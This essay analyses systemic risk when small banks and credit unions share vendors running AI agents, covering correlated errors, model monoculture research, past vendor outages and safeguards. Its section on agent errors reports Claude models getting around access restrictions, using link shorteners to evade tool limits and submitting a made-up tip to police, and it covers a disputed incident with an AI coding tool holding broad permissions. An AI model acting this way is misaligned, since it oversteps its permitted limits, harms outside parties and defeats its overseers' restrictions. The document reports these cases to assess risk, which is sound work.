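If a careful shared vendor cut the chance of a fault by four-fifths, to 0.4 percent, faults would hit an average of only 2 institutions a year. But with a single common cause, the standard deviation would still be about 32, ten times the figure for independent faults. The authorities would still have to prepare for a day when all 500 fail.

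Adding more institutions does little to reduce the relative variation when faults are correlated. Going from 500 institutions to 5,000 cuts the standard deviation from 31 percent of the average to 10 percent if faults are independent, but leaves it at more than twice the average if their correlation is 0.1. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) similarly proves that when agents share a model, part of the worst-case loss remains however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee both work at the Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary, gives only their own views and uses illustrative numbers.

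Nobody has published a value of *r* for the clients of a core processor. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) proposes a formula for the correlation between two banks' AI-driven decisions. The correlation starts from a baseline set by factors such as interest rates and, if both banks have adopted AI, rises with the overlap in their vendors. This is a reasonable way to think about *r*, but it doesn't provide a measured value.

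The number of wrong actions depends as much on how long the fault goes unnoticed as on how many institutions use the agent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent takes 40 actions a day at each of 500 institutions, gets 1 percent of them wrong, and goes undiscovered for ten days. It takes 20,000 actions a day, of which 200 are wrong, so it makes 2,000 wrong actions in all. If the vendor had first released the agent to 25 institutions and found the fault in the same ten days, there would have been 100 wrong actions.

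### Whether different models make different mistakes

Economists and computer scientists call reliance on one shared algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) first modeled this formally in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, firms hire one after another from the same pool, and each ranks the candidates using either its own judgment or a more accurate shared algorithm. A second firm using its own judgment may spot a good candidate whom the first overlooked, but if both use the algorithm, the second repeats the first one's mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that each firm can have good reason to choose the algorithm even though the firms would do better overall if none used it.

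*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) examined whether decision-makers that share data or models end up rejecting the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, depending on how each user adapted it. A borrower turned down by one credit union's lending agent might therefore be turned down by every other lender using that agent. Two vendors that adapted the same model differently might reach different decisions about that borrower.

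Mortgage lenders already share systems through which one error could reach many institutions. Han examined 24.4 million applications filed with 4,487 institutions in the six largest reporting states from 2019 to 2023. Two underwriting systems, owned by the government-sponsored mortgage companies, accounted for between 78 and 90 percent of all automated decisions each year. More than a third of lenders relied on a single provider for over 99 percent of theirs. These figures measure shared use, but they do not show that an update ever caused lenders to make the same mistake at the same time.

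*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest direct test of whether language models make the same mistakes, compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with more possible answers per question, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

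That last finding is a reason to doubt that competition will solve the problem. Today's models are far more accurate than the ones Kim and colleagues tested, so if the pattern has held, the mistakes they still make overlap more.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. These figures call for caution because some of the answers may have been in the models' training data and, more basically, because any sensible forecasters will err together when something unlikely happens. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that a claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one picks.

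These figures can't be used as *r* in the variance formula. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, while *r* would measure how often two institutions have a serious fault in the same year. A high overlap in wrong answers suggests that *r* is above zero between vendors, but it doesn't show how far above.

Some results are more reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss to society in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk there. But hiring is a forgiving case, because a firm that misses the best candidate still hires someone, while a mortgage payment has only one correct account. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies how far designers can keep accurate models from making the same errors. It cites earlier work showing that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that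 disagree about individual people. A vendor could therefore seek more varied models without necessarily giving up accuracy, though only up to a point.

### Three processors and three model providers

Because the three big core processors chose different model providers, some faults should reach only one processor's clients. If OpenAI's service goes down or an update makes its model worse at reading payment files, clients of FIS and Jack Henry should be unaffected as long as their agents use only Anthropic's and Google's models.

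In the invented example, suppose the 500 institutions were divided equally among three processors, each with a 2 percent chance each year of a fault that hits all its clients. If the faults were independent, the standard deviation of the number of institutions hit each year would fall from 70 to about 40. At least one processor would have a fault about once every 17 years, typically hitting about 167 institutions, and all three would have one in the same year about once in 125,000 years. If faults at any two processors instead had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be about 57, and more than half of the improvement would disappear.

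Kim and colleagues provide some evidence on how much using several models helps. They simulated employers that used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. When all the employers used one model, they interviewed the same people, and 75 percent of applicants got no interviews. That share fell to about 20 percent with 20 different models, but it would have been 0.3 percent with 20 independent rankings. Using only three models would lower the share by less than using 20 did.

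Agents that run on different models can still share other components. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats similar agent behavior and dependence on a few cloud and model providers as separate systemic risks. A fault in Amazon's cloud could stop agents regardless of which model they use. Because Fiserv's platform offers models from several companies, an error at another provider might still reach Fiserv's clients.

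The variety benefits the financial system as a whole but doesn't protect an individual credit union, which normally has only one core processor.

### Agent errors on record

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

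In the most instructive case for banks, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. It was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

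The model did not break any of the listed rules. A vendor's instructions to a banking agent will also be a list of forbidden actions, and anything the vendor leaves off the list will be missing at every client. The two months are also concerning because Anthropic built the model and ran the test itself. If the hypothetical agent that takes 200 wrong actions a day went unnoticed for 60 days, it would take 12,000 wrong actions.

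The cause of the second case is disputed. In December 2025, an interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported that it lasted 13 hours and followed changes made by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The Decoder reported that Amazon told Reuters the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

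The accounts are closer on permissions. In the Financial Times article, reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineer involved had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It later required a colleague's review for access to live systems. An Amazon spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that users configure which actions it may take. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, lists both versions.

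Amazon may be right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same interruption. For a credit union, though, blame matters less than how much access an agent has, because the credit union and its vendor control that access. An agent with more access than intended can do damage that nobody planned for.

No error by an AI agent at a core processor or CUSO appears to be on public record, but this is weak evidence of safety. The products are months old, Fiserv's agentOS has two confirmed users, both pilot institutions, and regulators keep vendor examinations confidential. A credit union that found a misposted paycheck would probably correct it without disclosing whether a clerk or an agent had made the mistake.

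### Why a vendor may notice first

Sharing an agent can also make its faults easier to detect, because the vendor has evidence from every client. In the example with 2,000 wrong actions, each institution sees about four in ten days, while the vendor can learn from 200 a day. The vendor might recognize a pattern within a day or two and repair the instructions once for all clients.

Suppose instead that each institution ran its own agent with the same error rate and took 60 days to notice a problem because it had so little evidence. The total would be 12,000 wrong actions, six times as many as with the shared agent. On these numbers, sharing an agent would lead to more wrong actions on the worst day but fewer in total.

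Fiserv's design partly supports this argument, because it puts Fiserv's own agents and those of outside partners under the same identity and audit controls. A central record in one format is much easier to search than 500 separate ones.

But the vendor, like an examiner, can recognize many of these errors only if it hears about complaints and corrections, so a client that fixes its own four errors without reporting them leaves both with less evidence.

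A vendor also can't rely on a second AI model to check the first. Kim and colleagues tested this by using some models to grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. They often overrated models from their own company even more. A vendor that used one OpenAI model to check another might therefore miss errors that both make.

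### Ordinary safeguards and their limits

Most of the useful protections are older than AI. Their limits are easiest to see with the 500-institution example.

A staged release gives the new agent to a few clients first. With 25 institutions, the ten-day total falls from 2,000 wrong actions to 100, but only if the vendor still finds the fault in ten days. If the vendor usually notices a problem after about 200 errors, a full release reaches that number in one day and the pilot takes twenty. The total harm is the same, but it all falls on the 25 pilot clients. The vendor therefore has to check the pilot's work actively. If reviewers recheck a random 500 of the pilot's 10,000 actions, they can expect to find five errors.

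A ten-day pilot can also miss conditions that come later, such as month-end or tax-refund season. Security fixes create pressure to skip the stages. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, since attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. Yet CrowdStrike's faulty security update of 2024 showed how much damage a fast release can do. A vendor can stage a model provider's update only if the provider keeps the old version available. Otherwise, all 500 institutions may get the new version at once.

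A person who approves every change can still miss many errors. At 40 actions a day and two minutes each, a clerk would spend 80 minutes a day approving the agent's work, and 99 of every 100 items would be fine. Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders worry that people in this position stop noticing mistakes. If the clerks caught half of the 2,000 errors, the other 1,000 would still go through. Approval also depends on what the screen shows. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, said of the November patches that "the person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Requiring approval only for large, unusual or irreversible actions would probably work better, because the clerk would have time to open the file.

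Transaction caps limit the size of each mistake. With a cap of $500, the 2,000 wrong actions could still move up to $1 million, so an agent also needs a daily limit on the total it can move, and the vendor needs one across all its clients. Caps don't prevent errors that have no dollar amount, such as a changed address that sends a new debit card to a stranger.

Daily reconciliation compares the institution's books with the payment networks' records and its settlement account. It reliably finds missing payments, duplicate payments and wrong amounts, as well as gaps like those that left customers without their money when the fintech middleman Synapse failed in 2024. It will not find a $1,200 paycheck posted to the wrong member, because the institution received and credited the same amount. To catch that error, someone has to compare names with account numbers or ask the member.

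Reversing a payment works well inside one institution, as long as the wrong recipient has not spent the money. It gets harder once the payment leaves the institution. On the ACH network, which carries most US payrolls, a bank generally has five banking days to reverse an erroneous payment. If discovery takes ten days, the earliest errors can no longer be reversed this way. Wires and instant payments are final, so the bank has to ask for the money back. The vendor also has to work out which of its 200,000 actions were wrong, and rerunning them may not reproduce the original decisions. Han found that a newer Claude Opus model no longer accepted the setting that reduces randomness. Keeping each decision's inputs, tool results and model version is more dependable than trying to recreate the decision later.

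Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that detection and reversal cannot work against irreversible harm, so only prevention counts. Their proof assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action in time. That conclusion is too strong for ordinary banking, because a bank that holds every wire until a person approves it can sometimes stop a bad one before it goes out. Their argument is still a good reason to put the strictest limits on payments that nobody can recall.

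Four of the biggest US banks let outside agents used by their customers see accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A small institution could ask for the same limit on its vendor's agent. It would lose much of the labor saving, because someone would have to post what the agent proposed. But if a model update caused errors, the agent could only make bad suggestions, not post them.

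If each institution has its own off switch, a credit union can stop the agent without waiting for the vendor to agree that something is wrong. The switch does not correct entries already made, and it helps only if somebody has noticed the errors. Staff must also take over the agent's work. Forty exceptions a day at five minutes each take more than three hours, which is manageable for a credit union that has kept a trained clerk but very hard for one that has not. If all 500 institutions switched the agent off on the same morning, their staff would have 20,000 exceptions a day to process by hand.

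## What past failures at shared vendors did

Small institutions have had to work by hand before. In late 2023, about 60 US credit unions had outages lasting up to sixteen days after criminals attacked a technology company that some of the credit unions knew only as their vendor's supplier. No AI agent caused that failure, and none is known to have caused the larger failures at shared vendors since then. But these failures show how long recovery takes and what customers can still do in the meantime, which an invented example would have to assume.

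| Vendor and date | Cause | Institutions affected | Time to recover | What customers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing Operations, November 2023 | Ransomware | About 60 US credit unions | 16 days | Online banking and bill payment (at one credit union) |
| Synapse, May 2024 | Bankruptcy, with ledgers that disagreed | 4 partner banks | 6 months to return 85 percent of the money held | Access to their money |
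| C-Edge, July 2024 | Ransomware | Nearly 300 Indian banks | 1 to 2 days | ATM cash and instant payments |
| TruStage, July 2026 | Cyberattack | Unconfirmed; the company says it serves 93 percent of US credit unions | Unfinished after 4 months | Prompt insurance claims and retirement withdrawals |

### Thirteen events, 742 reports

The NCUA makes credit unions report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours, even if it began at a vendor. In the rule's first year, from September 2023 through August 2024, they filed 1,072 reports. Vendors were involved in 742 of these (69 percent), according to NCUA's *Cybersecurity Briefing* (2024), and all 742 came from 13 events. The largest event affected 234 credit unions and the second largest 200.

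Vendors' share is much smaller when counted by incident instead of by report. The other 330 reports concerned problems such as ransomware, email fraud and attacks on cash machines. If each was a separate incident at one credit union, vendors accounted for only 13 of 343 incidents, or about 4 percent. Vendor failures were rare, but they affected an average of 57 credit unions at a time, as one would expect from common-cause failure.

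The NCUA's briefing did not name the 13 events. According to the Virginia Credit Union League, the agency had earlier counted 892 incidents in the rule's first seven months, 73 percent of which involved a third party. That leaves about 90 vendor reports for the rest of the year, so the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cannot have been either of the two largest events.

Credit unions reported 588 incidents in the year to April 2026, according to NCUA's *Cybersecurity and Credit Union System Resilience Report* (2026). The 2025 edition gave 539 for the year before. The NCUA identified no systemic threat in either year. It did not give the share of incidents that involved vendors, so 69 percent seems to be the latest figure for that share. Both totals are far below the earlier 1,072, perhaps because no vendor failure affected 200 credit unions at once, but the NCUA did not explain the drop.

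These counts are approximate. Until the NCUA added an online form in January 2025, its staff typed in each report by hand and chose from 107 incident types. When they checked 831 reports, they found inconsistent labels.

### Sixteen days without a core system

Ongoing Operations sold cloud hosting and disaster recovery, the service a credit union would rely on if its own systems failed. On November 26, 2023, the company suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The American Banker headline *Citrix software bug leads to outages at 60 credit unions* attributes the outages to a flaw in another company's software.

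FedComp, a core processor for small credit unions, used Ongoing Operations for its cloud service, so the core systems of FedComp's clients went down too. Ongoing Operations was a fourth party to those clients, so a credit union could have vetted FedComp thoroughly without checking the security of the company that hosted it.

The affected credit unions together had about $912 million in assets and 93,000 members, according to the NCUA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the NCUA's Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). They averaged about $15 million in assets and 1,550 members each, and none had more than $100 million in assets. Mountain Valley Federal Credit Union in Peru, New York, was larger than most of them, with $52.5 million in assets and 4,647 members, according to CU Times' *Days Into Ransomware Attack, Many CUs Remain ‘Non-Operational’* (2023).

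Mountain Valley's members lost online banking and bill payment but could still use debit cards and get cash from ATMs or a branch. Cards often keep working in such an outage because the card processor can approve purchases against a stored balance or a fixed limit, but someone has to post those purchases to members' accounts once the core system is running again. The NCUA told The Record that all the affected credit unions were fully operational as of December 12 (*Credit union services restored after ransomware attack*). CU Times (2023) reported that Mountain Valley was still posting debit card transactions on December 14. Greene put the loss of digital access at about three weeks, slightly longer than the NCUA's dates imply.

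The NCUA alerted the Treasury, the bank regulators, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency. But it struggled to find out which credit unions were down, partly because the vendor had no duty to tell it. According to the NCUA Office of Inspector General, bank regulators knew little about the attack because the vendor mainly served credit unions. Other agencies and state supervisors with power over vendors could not gather enough information either. This weakens the argument that the NCUA can depend on other agencies' examinations. It also shows that legal power to examine a vendor is of little use in an emergency if nobody has examined that vendor before.

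The NCUA's own procedures for cyber incidents and for credit unions short of cash were also poorly connected, which could have delayed emergency funding. The NCUA said the affected credit unions had enough cash, so the attack did not test this weakness. Its staff drafted a review with 29 recommendations, but the inspector general found it still unfinished in 2025. The NCUA then promised to finish it by March 31, 2026.

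### India cuts off a vendor to protect the payment system

C-Edge's clients regained service much sooner, although there were five times as many of them. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's retail payment systems, disconnected C-Edge to keep ransomware from spreading. NPCI warned in *Interruption in retail payments* (July 31, 2024) that customers of all the banks C-Edge served would lose access to those systems during the disconnection.

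KPMG (2024) reported that the attack mainly hit Brontoo Technology Solutions, a company that worked closely with C-Edge. The attackers may have entered through a badly configured server running Jenkins, a tool that developers use to build and release software. Brontoo was at least one step further removed from the banks than C-Edge, the vendor they had hired.

The Hindu's *Customers at several small-sized banks affected* reported that customers could not withdraw cash from ATMs or use UPI, India's instant payment system, although other banking services worked normally. The NPCI confirmed that the attack had not reached the banks' own systems, and it reconnected C-Edge after an independent forensic firm had checked the vendor's systems. Reuters' *Small Indian banks back online after ransomware attack, payments authority says* reported that the banks were offline for a day, while officials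 told The Hindu that customers had had trouble for two days.

The C-Edge case is the clearest example of a system-wide authority managing a vendor's failure. No single bank could have cut C-Edge off from the whole payment system, and an examiner working from an annual plan would have been too slow. The NPCI protected everyone else's payments by stopping those of nearly 300 banks, including any whose part of C-Edge's systems was not compromised. According to KPMG, the NPCI had known about the attack since July 26, five days before its public notice.

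The figures also support skeptics of systemic risk. Reuters reported that the attack affected one fifth of India's roughly 1,500 cooperative and regional rural banks, but those banks handled less than 1 percent of the country's payment volume, according to an industry official quoted in Rediff's *Ransomware Attack Hits C-Edge, Disrupts Banking Services*.

### Bad updates, lost power and heat

Vendors also fail without an attack. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. The number of small banks and credit unions affected is unconfirmed. The vendor of an AI agent could face the same problem. Even if it could correct the agent's instructions with one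 change, someone would still have to fix what the agent had already done at every client.

In January 2025, a power failure at FIS disrupted deposits and payments at Capital One, one of the largest US banks, for several days. Capital One had far more technology staff than any community bank, but its customers still had to wait for FIS to restore service. The number of small FIS clients that lost service is unconfirmed.

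A Fiserv outage in May 2025 interrupted Zelle, the payment service many US banks share, and left customers unable to reach accounts or make transfers. The Credit Union Connection reported that credit unions were hit hardest because many have small technology teams and depend heavily on Fiserv. Fiserv had not explained the cause when that article appeared. An earlier Fiserv failure, in February 2021, lasted longer. Winter storms hit Texas, where Fiserv had servers, and a credit union nearly 2,000 miles away in New Bedford, Massachusetts, went into a fourth day without online banking, mobile banking or bill payment, according to CU Times' *Storms Freeze Online Banking for Unclear Number of Fiserv Credit Unions* (2021).

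Overheating caused the September 2026 outage that Pape reported at 23 credit unions. The vendor's name and the length of the outage are unconfirmed. Vendors normally prepare for such failures by keeping a second data center and practicing the switch to it. CU\*Answers' *HA Rollover Gap Analysis Report* (2026) describes a practice switch in March 2026. Staff redirected web traffic to servers in Las Vegas between 3:34 and 3:54 a.m., and there were few support calls on Monday. A planned switch before dawn is much easier than one during an emergency, but a credit union can at least ask its vendor for a similar report.

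Switching sites would not undo an AI agent's wrong entries, since the second site would have copied them.

### Thefts that interrupt nothing

In August 2025, hackers broke into Marquis Software, which sells marketing and compliance software to banks and credit unions, and took personal data on customers of dozens of its clients. The total number of people affected is unconfirmed. In November 2026, a flaw in one piece of software led to warnings of a possible data breach at dozens of Irish credit unions (Ní Aodha, 2026, *Dozens of credit unions alerted to potential data breach following cyberattack*). The attackers may have obtained members' lists of saved payees, with bank account numbers and addresses, but they did not get account balances.

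Members could easily have missed either theft, since this kind of breach can happen without interrupting service. Restoring a system does not end the harm, because a criminal who knows whom a member regularly pays can still send a convincing fake invoice months later.

A bank might rank a marketing vendor like Marquis low on its list of critical suppliers because the bank could operate for weeks without it. A bank could similarly underestimate the risk of an AI agent that only reads records, because the agent cannot misdirect a paycheck. If the agent can read every loan file at hundreds of institutions, whoever breaks into it may be able to read them too.

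### Four months at TruStage

TruStage sells insurance, loan protection and retirement plans to credit unions and their members. *CU vendor TruStage faces 14 suits over monthslong outage* (Pape, 2026) reports that the company claims to serve 93 percent of credit unions. That would be about 4,000 institutions. After discovering a cyberattack on July 11, 2026, TruStage took systems offline and brought in regulators, police and outside security experts, according to a briefing summarized by MCUL, a credit union association. What regulators have required of TruStage since then is unconfirmed.

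TruStage (2026) described the attack as particularly broad and said it had rebuilt parts of its infrastructure instead of switching them back on. In August, it expected most key processes to be running by the middle of that month. Mandiant, the security firm TruStage had hired, found the company's operating environment clean in October, but TruStage (2026) still listed its status as "Investigating" on November 10, four months after the attack.

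Members could still use their cards and withdraw their savings, because TruStage does not run credit unions' core systems. The attack most hurt people who needed a claim paid or wanted to withdraw retirement money. *TruStage Cybersecurity Incident* (2026), an update from CrossState, the credit union association for New Jersey and Pennsylvania, reported that as of November 4 TruStage had processed about 90 percent of the lending claims it received before the attack but had a large backlog of newer ones. A borrower who became disabled in August could therefore still be waiting for insurance to cover the loan payments. Retirement savers also faced long delays in getting loans and withdrawals.

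The outage also left some records out of date or in doubt. About 3 percent of retirement plan participants could see balances that might not be current, and some annuity values might not be current either. More than 10,000 files of employer contributions had arrived, and TruStage was still entering them through temporary processes. It hired an independent auditor to check its method for adjusting the earnings on those contributions. It was also looking for insurance premiums it might have collected by mistake while working around the outage. These problems could occur without an attacker changing any balance, because money kept arriving while the systems that should have recorded it were down.

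Staff who take over from a faulty AI agent could cause similar trouble. Turning the agent off stops its errors, but clerks who are out of practice or using a temporary spreadsheet may add their own. The institution then has to distinguish the agent's mistakes from the clerks' mistakes.

A credit union filed a class action against TruStage in July. *Credit union sues TruStage over cybersecurity incident* (Pape, 2026) describes the case as an early test of whether vendors are liable for the security they promise. By August 12, TruStage faced 14 suits, whose outcomes are unconfirmed. Even a complete victory would come long after members needed their claims paid, so the right to sue is a weak substitute for a backup plan.

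TruStage may have more credit union clients than any core processor, but members could still buy groceries when it failed. The number of institutions a vendor serves is therefore a poor measure of harm unless we also know what the vendor does for them. Losing a core system for four months would be much worse, even if it affected only a tenth as many credit unions.

### Synapse and the missing record of who owned what

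Synapse is the closest precedent for an AI agent that corrupts account records, because the main problem for depositors was that nobody could reliably say how much each of them owned. Synapse was a middleman between banks and fintech companies. The fintech companies offered accounts through apps but had no bank charters. When a customer deposited money through an app, Synapse placed it at a partner bank and recorded the customer's balance in its own ledger.

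Most of the money sat in pooled accounts that a bank held "for the benefit of" many customers. The bank could see the pool's total but needed Synapse's ledger to divide it. Suppose a pool holds $10 million but the ledger shows $13 million owed to customers. The bank could pay customers in full as they asked until the money ran out, pay everyone 77 cents on the dollar, or freeze the pool and investigate. It cannot tell from its own records whether $3 million is missing or which customers' balances the ledger might overstate.

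#### From bankruptcy to frozen accounts

Synapse filed for bankruptcy on April 22, 2024, hoping to sell its assets. A $9.7 million sale to TabaPay collapsed in May after Synapse failed to reach a settlement with Evolve Bank & Trust over customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*. Evolve, one of four partner banks, told the court it had lost access to Synapse's computer systems and had to freeze accounts. At a hearing on May 13, the parties argued over who was to blame, but nobody disputed that customers had lost access to their funds, according to the trustee's report posted by Cravath (2024).

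News reports put the number of customers at more than 100,000. Jelena McWilliams, a former FDIC chair who became trustee through the court process on May 24, called the effect on them "devastating" in a letter to federal regulators. Many could not pay for food or basic living expenses, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*. Deposit insurance did not reimburse them, because none of the four banks had failed.

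In June, McWilliams reported that customers were owed $85 million more than the banks held for them. Banking Dive reported that Judge Martin Barash wanted a solution but doubted that the bankruptcy court could provide one, because the missing money did not belong to Synapse.

#### Why reconciliation took months

The banks had to match their records with a ledger that another company designed. Synapse used several banks for different functions, sometimes for the same fintech company, so a single customer's deposits and withdrawals might have gone through different banks. McWilliams could not determine whether transfers among the banks had increased or reduced each bank's shortfall, according to NBC Los Angeles.

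Evolve struggled with the reconciliation because the ledger was complex and the people who understood it were no longer available. PYMNTS's *Synapse Hearing Highlights Frustration With Banking-as-a-Service Complexities* reports that Synapse, which was bankrupt, also had no money to hire a forensic accountant. According to a filing on Cravath's site, Evolve finished its reconciliation on October 18, nearly five months after McWilliams took over.

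By November 12, the banks had returned over $187 million, or 85 percent, of the $219 million they reportedly held in May, according to the trustee's filing on Cravath's site. They later paid out most of the rest. But Synapse's ledger showed customers owning $65 million to $95 million more than the $219 million. If both figures cover the same accounts, the shortfall was about 30 to 43 percent of what the banks held. PYMNTS's *Frozen Funds Still Unresolved as Synapse Bankruptcy Nears Conclusion* described the shortfall as unresolved.

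#### The accounts that did match

A smaller group of customers had demand deposit accounts, the ordinary type used for checking. Another filing on Cravath's site shows that in July 2024 McWilliams knew of no reported shortfall in those accounts. The cash at the banks matched the amount owed to these customers in the ledger, and she expected the banks to repay the remaining money soon.

This supports the view that each institution should manage its own vendor risk. A partner bank that had kept its own daily record of what each customer owned could have found a discrepancy early and paid customers without Synapse's help. The comparison is imperfect because the pooled accounts held most of the money and may have had more complicated transfers. But it suggests that keeping an independent record helps customers more than keeping extensive documentation of the vendor's finances.

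Regulators drew a similar conclusion after the accounts froze. In September 2024 the FDIC proposed requiring banks to keep accurate records of who owns the money in certain pooled accounts and to reconcile them daily. It is unconfirmed whether the FDIC has adopted that rule. In August 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took action against Synapse over its records and sought a $1 penalty, a token amount that could let customers receive money from a federal fund for victims.

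#### How far the comparison goes

A small bank depends on its core processor for the same kind of record. If an AI agent changes balances there, the bank may have no separate list of what each customer should own. Payment files, old backups and customers' statements would help a great deal, but someone would still have to decide which of the agent's entries were wrong.

A core processor would usually be better able to help than Synapse was. It would still have its staff and money, and because its clients use the same format, it could write one program to search all their records for suspicious entries. A misposted paycheck is also usually still inside the credit union, whereas part of the money in Synapse's ledger could not be found at any bank.

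Lost knowledge could still be a problem. Synapse's banks needed help from people who had left, and an institution investigating an agent might need a model version that its provider has retired. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more likely such a loss becomes. An institution could reduce the risk by keeping a daily copy of its balances and transactions outside the vendor's control. The copy would have to include each day's changes and their causes, since balances alone would preserve any mistakes.

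### Who waited longest, and whether anyone failed

How long customers wait for service to return seems to depend more on whether there is a trustworthy copy of the systems and records to restore than on what caused the failure. Attackers caused both the one-day outage at C-Edge in India and the four-month recovery at TruStage. C-Edge came back quickly after auditors confirmed that the rest of its systems were clean, while TruStage had to rebuild. Synapse's banks had no reliable record to restore.

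In a 2025 survey of financial institutions, 49 percent had experienced a cyber incident at a vendor within the past year, according to Credit Union Business' *How Credit Unions Can Turn Third-Party Risk Management into a Member Service*. Recovery took less than 60 days for 66 percent of institutions and more than 90 days for 8 percent. These figures are less precise than they look because respondents may have defined "incident" and "full recovery" differently.

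Small clients probably wait longer than large ones when recovery depends on their own staff, but these cases do not prove it, because the affected clients of Ongoing Operations and C-Edge were all small. A fair test would compare large and small clients of the same vendor during the same outage. Kotidis and Schreft did this for payments and found that large banks performed better. Capital One's long wait in 2025 suggests that size helps much less when every client is waiting for the vendor to restore the same system.

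No bank or credit union is known to have failed because of these incidents or had a run after them. After the Ongoing Operations attack, members could still get cash, and the government repeated publicly that it insured their deposits. Synapse's customers had good reason to withdraw everything, but the freeze prevented them, so their case is weak evidence about whether wrong balances would cause a run at an institution that stayed open.

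Warnings can cause disruption too. In July 2024 the NCUA received intelligence about a possible threat to credit unions, and it warned them by telephone in September. Many suspected that the call was a scam. One credit union briefly shut down because it feared an imminent attack, according to the NCUA Office of Inspector General. The threat may have come from a credit union service organization, but the NCUA could not get the information it needed from that organization. In 2026 the agency adopted a system for sending digitally signed messages, so credit unions can now check that an alert is real. An alert about a faulty AI agent would need the same protection, plus enough detail for a credit union to turn off the agent and stay open.

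### Outages are better evidence than silence

These failures are good evidence of what happens after an agent stops working or a vendor has to turn it off. Customers who lose online banking have much the same problem whether the cause is ransomware, heat or an AI model. The failures are much less useful for estimating how often agents will make wrong entries, because people noticed most of them quickly. Even the NCUA's incident counts would leave out misposted payments unless the credit unions considered them reportable.

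The cause of a failure can be hard to find even when the failure is public. When JPMorgan Chase had trouble on November 16, 2026, customers of other banks had slower payments to and from Chase. Chase blamed a software bug and called the incident isolated, according to *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* (Veiga, 2026). Betz reported that Bank of America's chief executive blamed AI security patching for the recent outages. Both accounts could be true if a patch introduced the bug, but Chase did not say that one had.

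In the week before the Chase problem, a separate Microsoft outage interrupted Outlook and Teams for hours during an upgrade. Microsoft said there was "no indication" that AI agents had caused it. A small credit union whose vendor runs agents could not independently check such a statement unless its contract gave it the agents' logs.

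## Whether a small institution can check its vendor or leave it

The view that each institution should manage its own vendors assumes that a credit union can ask its vendor for an agent's logs and take its business elsewhere if the vendor refuses. In January 2026, banks, trade groups and Fiserv answered the OCC's November request for information on core providers. The banks and their trade groups mostly complained that a small bank sees too little of what it is buying and cannot afford to leave.

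### What a client receives and what it would need

A core processor typically sends its clients an audit report, answers to a standard questionnaire and a summary of its latest recovery test. The audit report is usually a SOC (System and Organization Controls) report, for which an outside accounting firm tests the vendor's controls, often over six months or a year. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect clients' financial statements. A SOC 2 report always covers security, and the vendor can add other subjects. One of these optional subjects, "processing integrity", covers whether the system handles transactions completely and accurately, and it comes closest to covering an agent's mistakes.

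The auditor may also leave out the vendor's suppliers, which accountants call a carve-out. A credit union could then read a clean report on an AI agent even though the auditor tested nothing at the company that supplies the agent's model. Even a report that covers the suppliers mostly shows whether the vendor followed its own procedures. For example, an auditor can confirm that a manager approved a new model without finding out whether the model posts paychecks to the right members.

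To judge the payment-exceptions agent in the earlier examples, a credit union would need more specific information.

| Information | What the credit union could do with it |
|---|---|
| The agent's permissions | See whether it can change an address or send a wire as well as post a deposit |
| Test results | Compare its error rate with a clerk's |
| Error logs | Find the members whom a known fault affected |
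| Notice of model changes | Test the new version before it works on real accounts |
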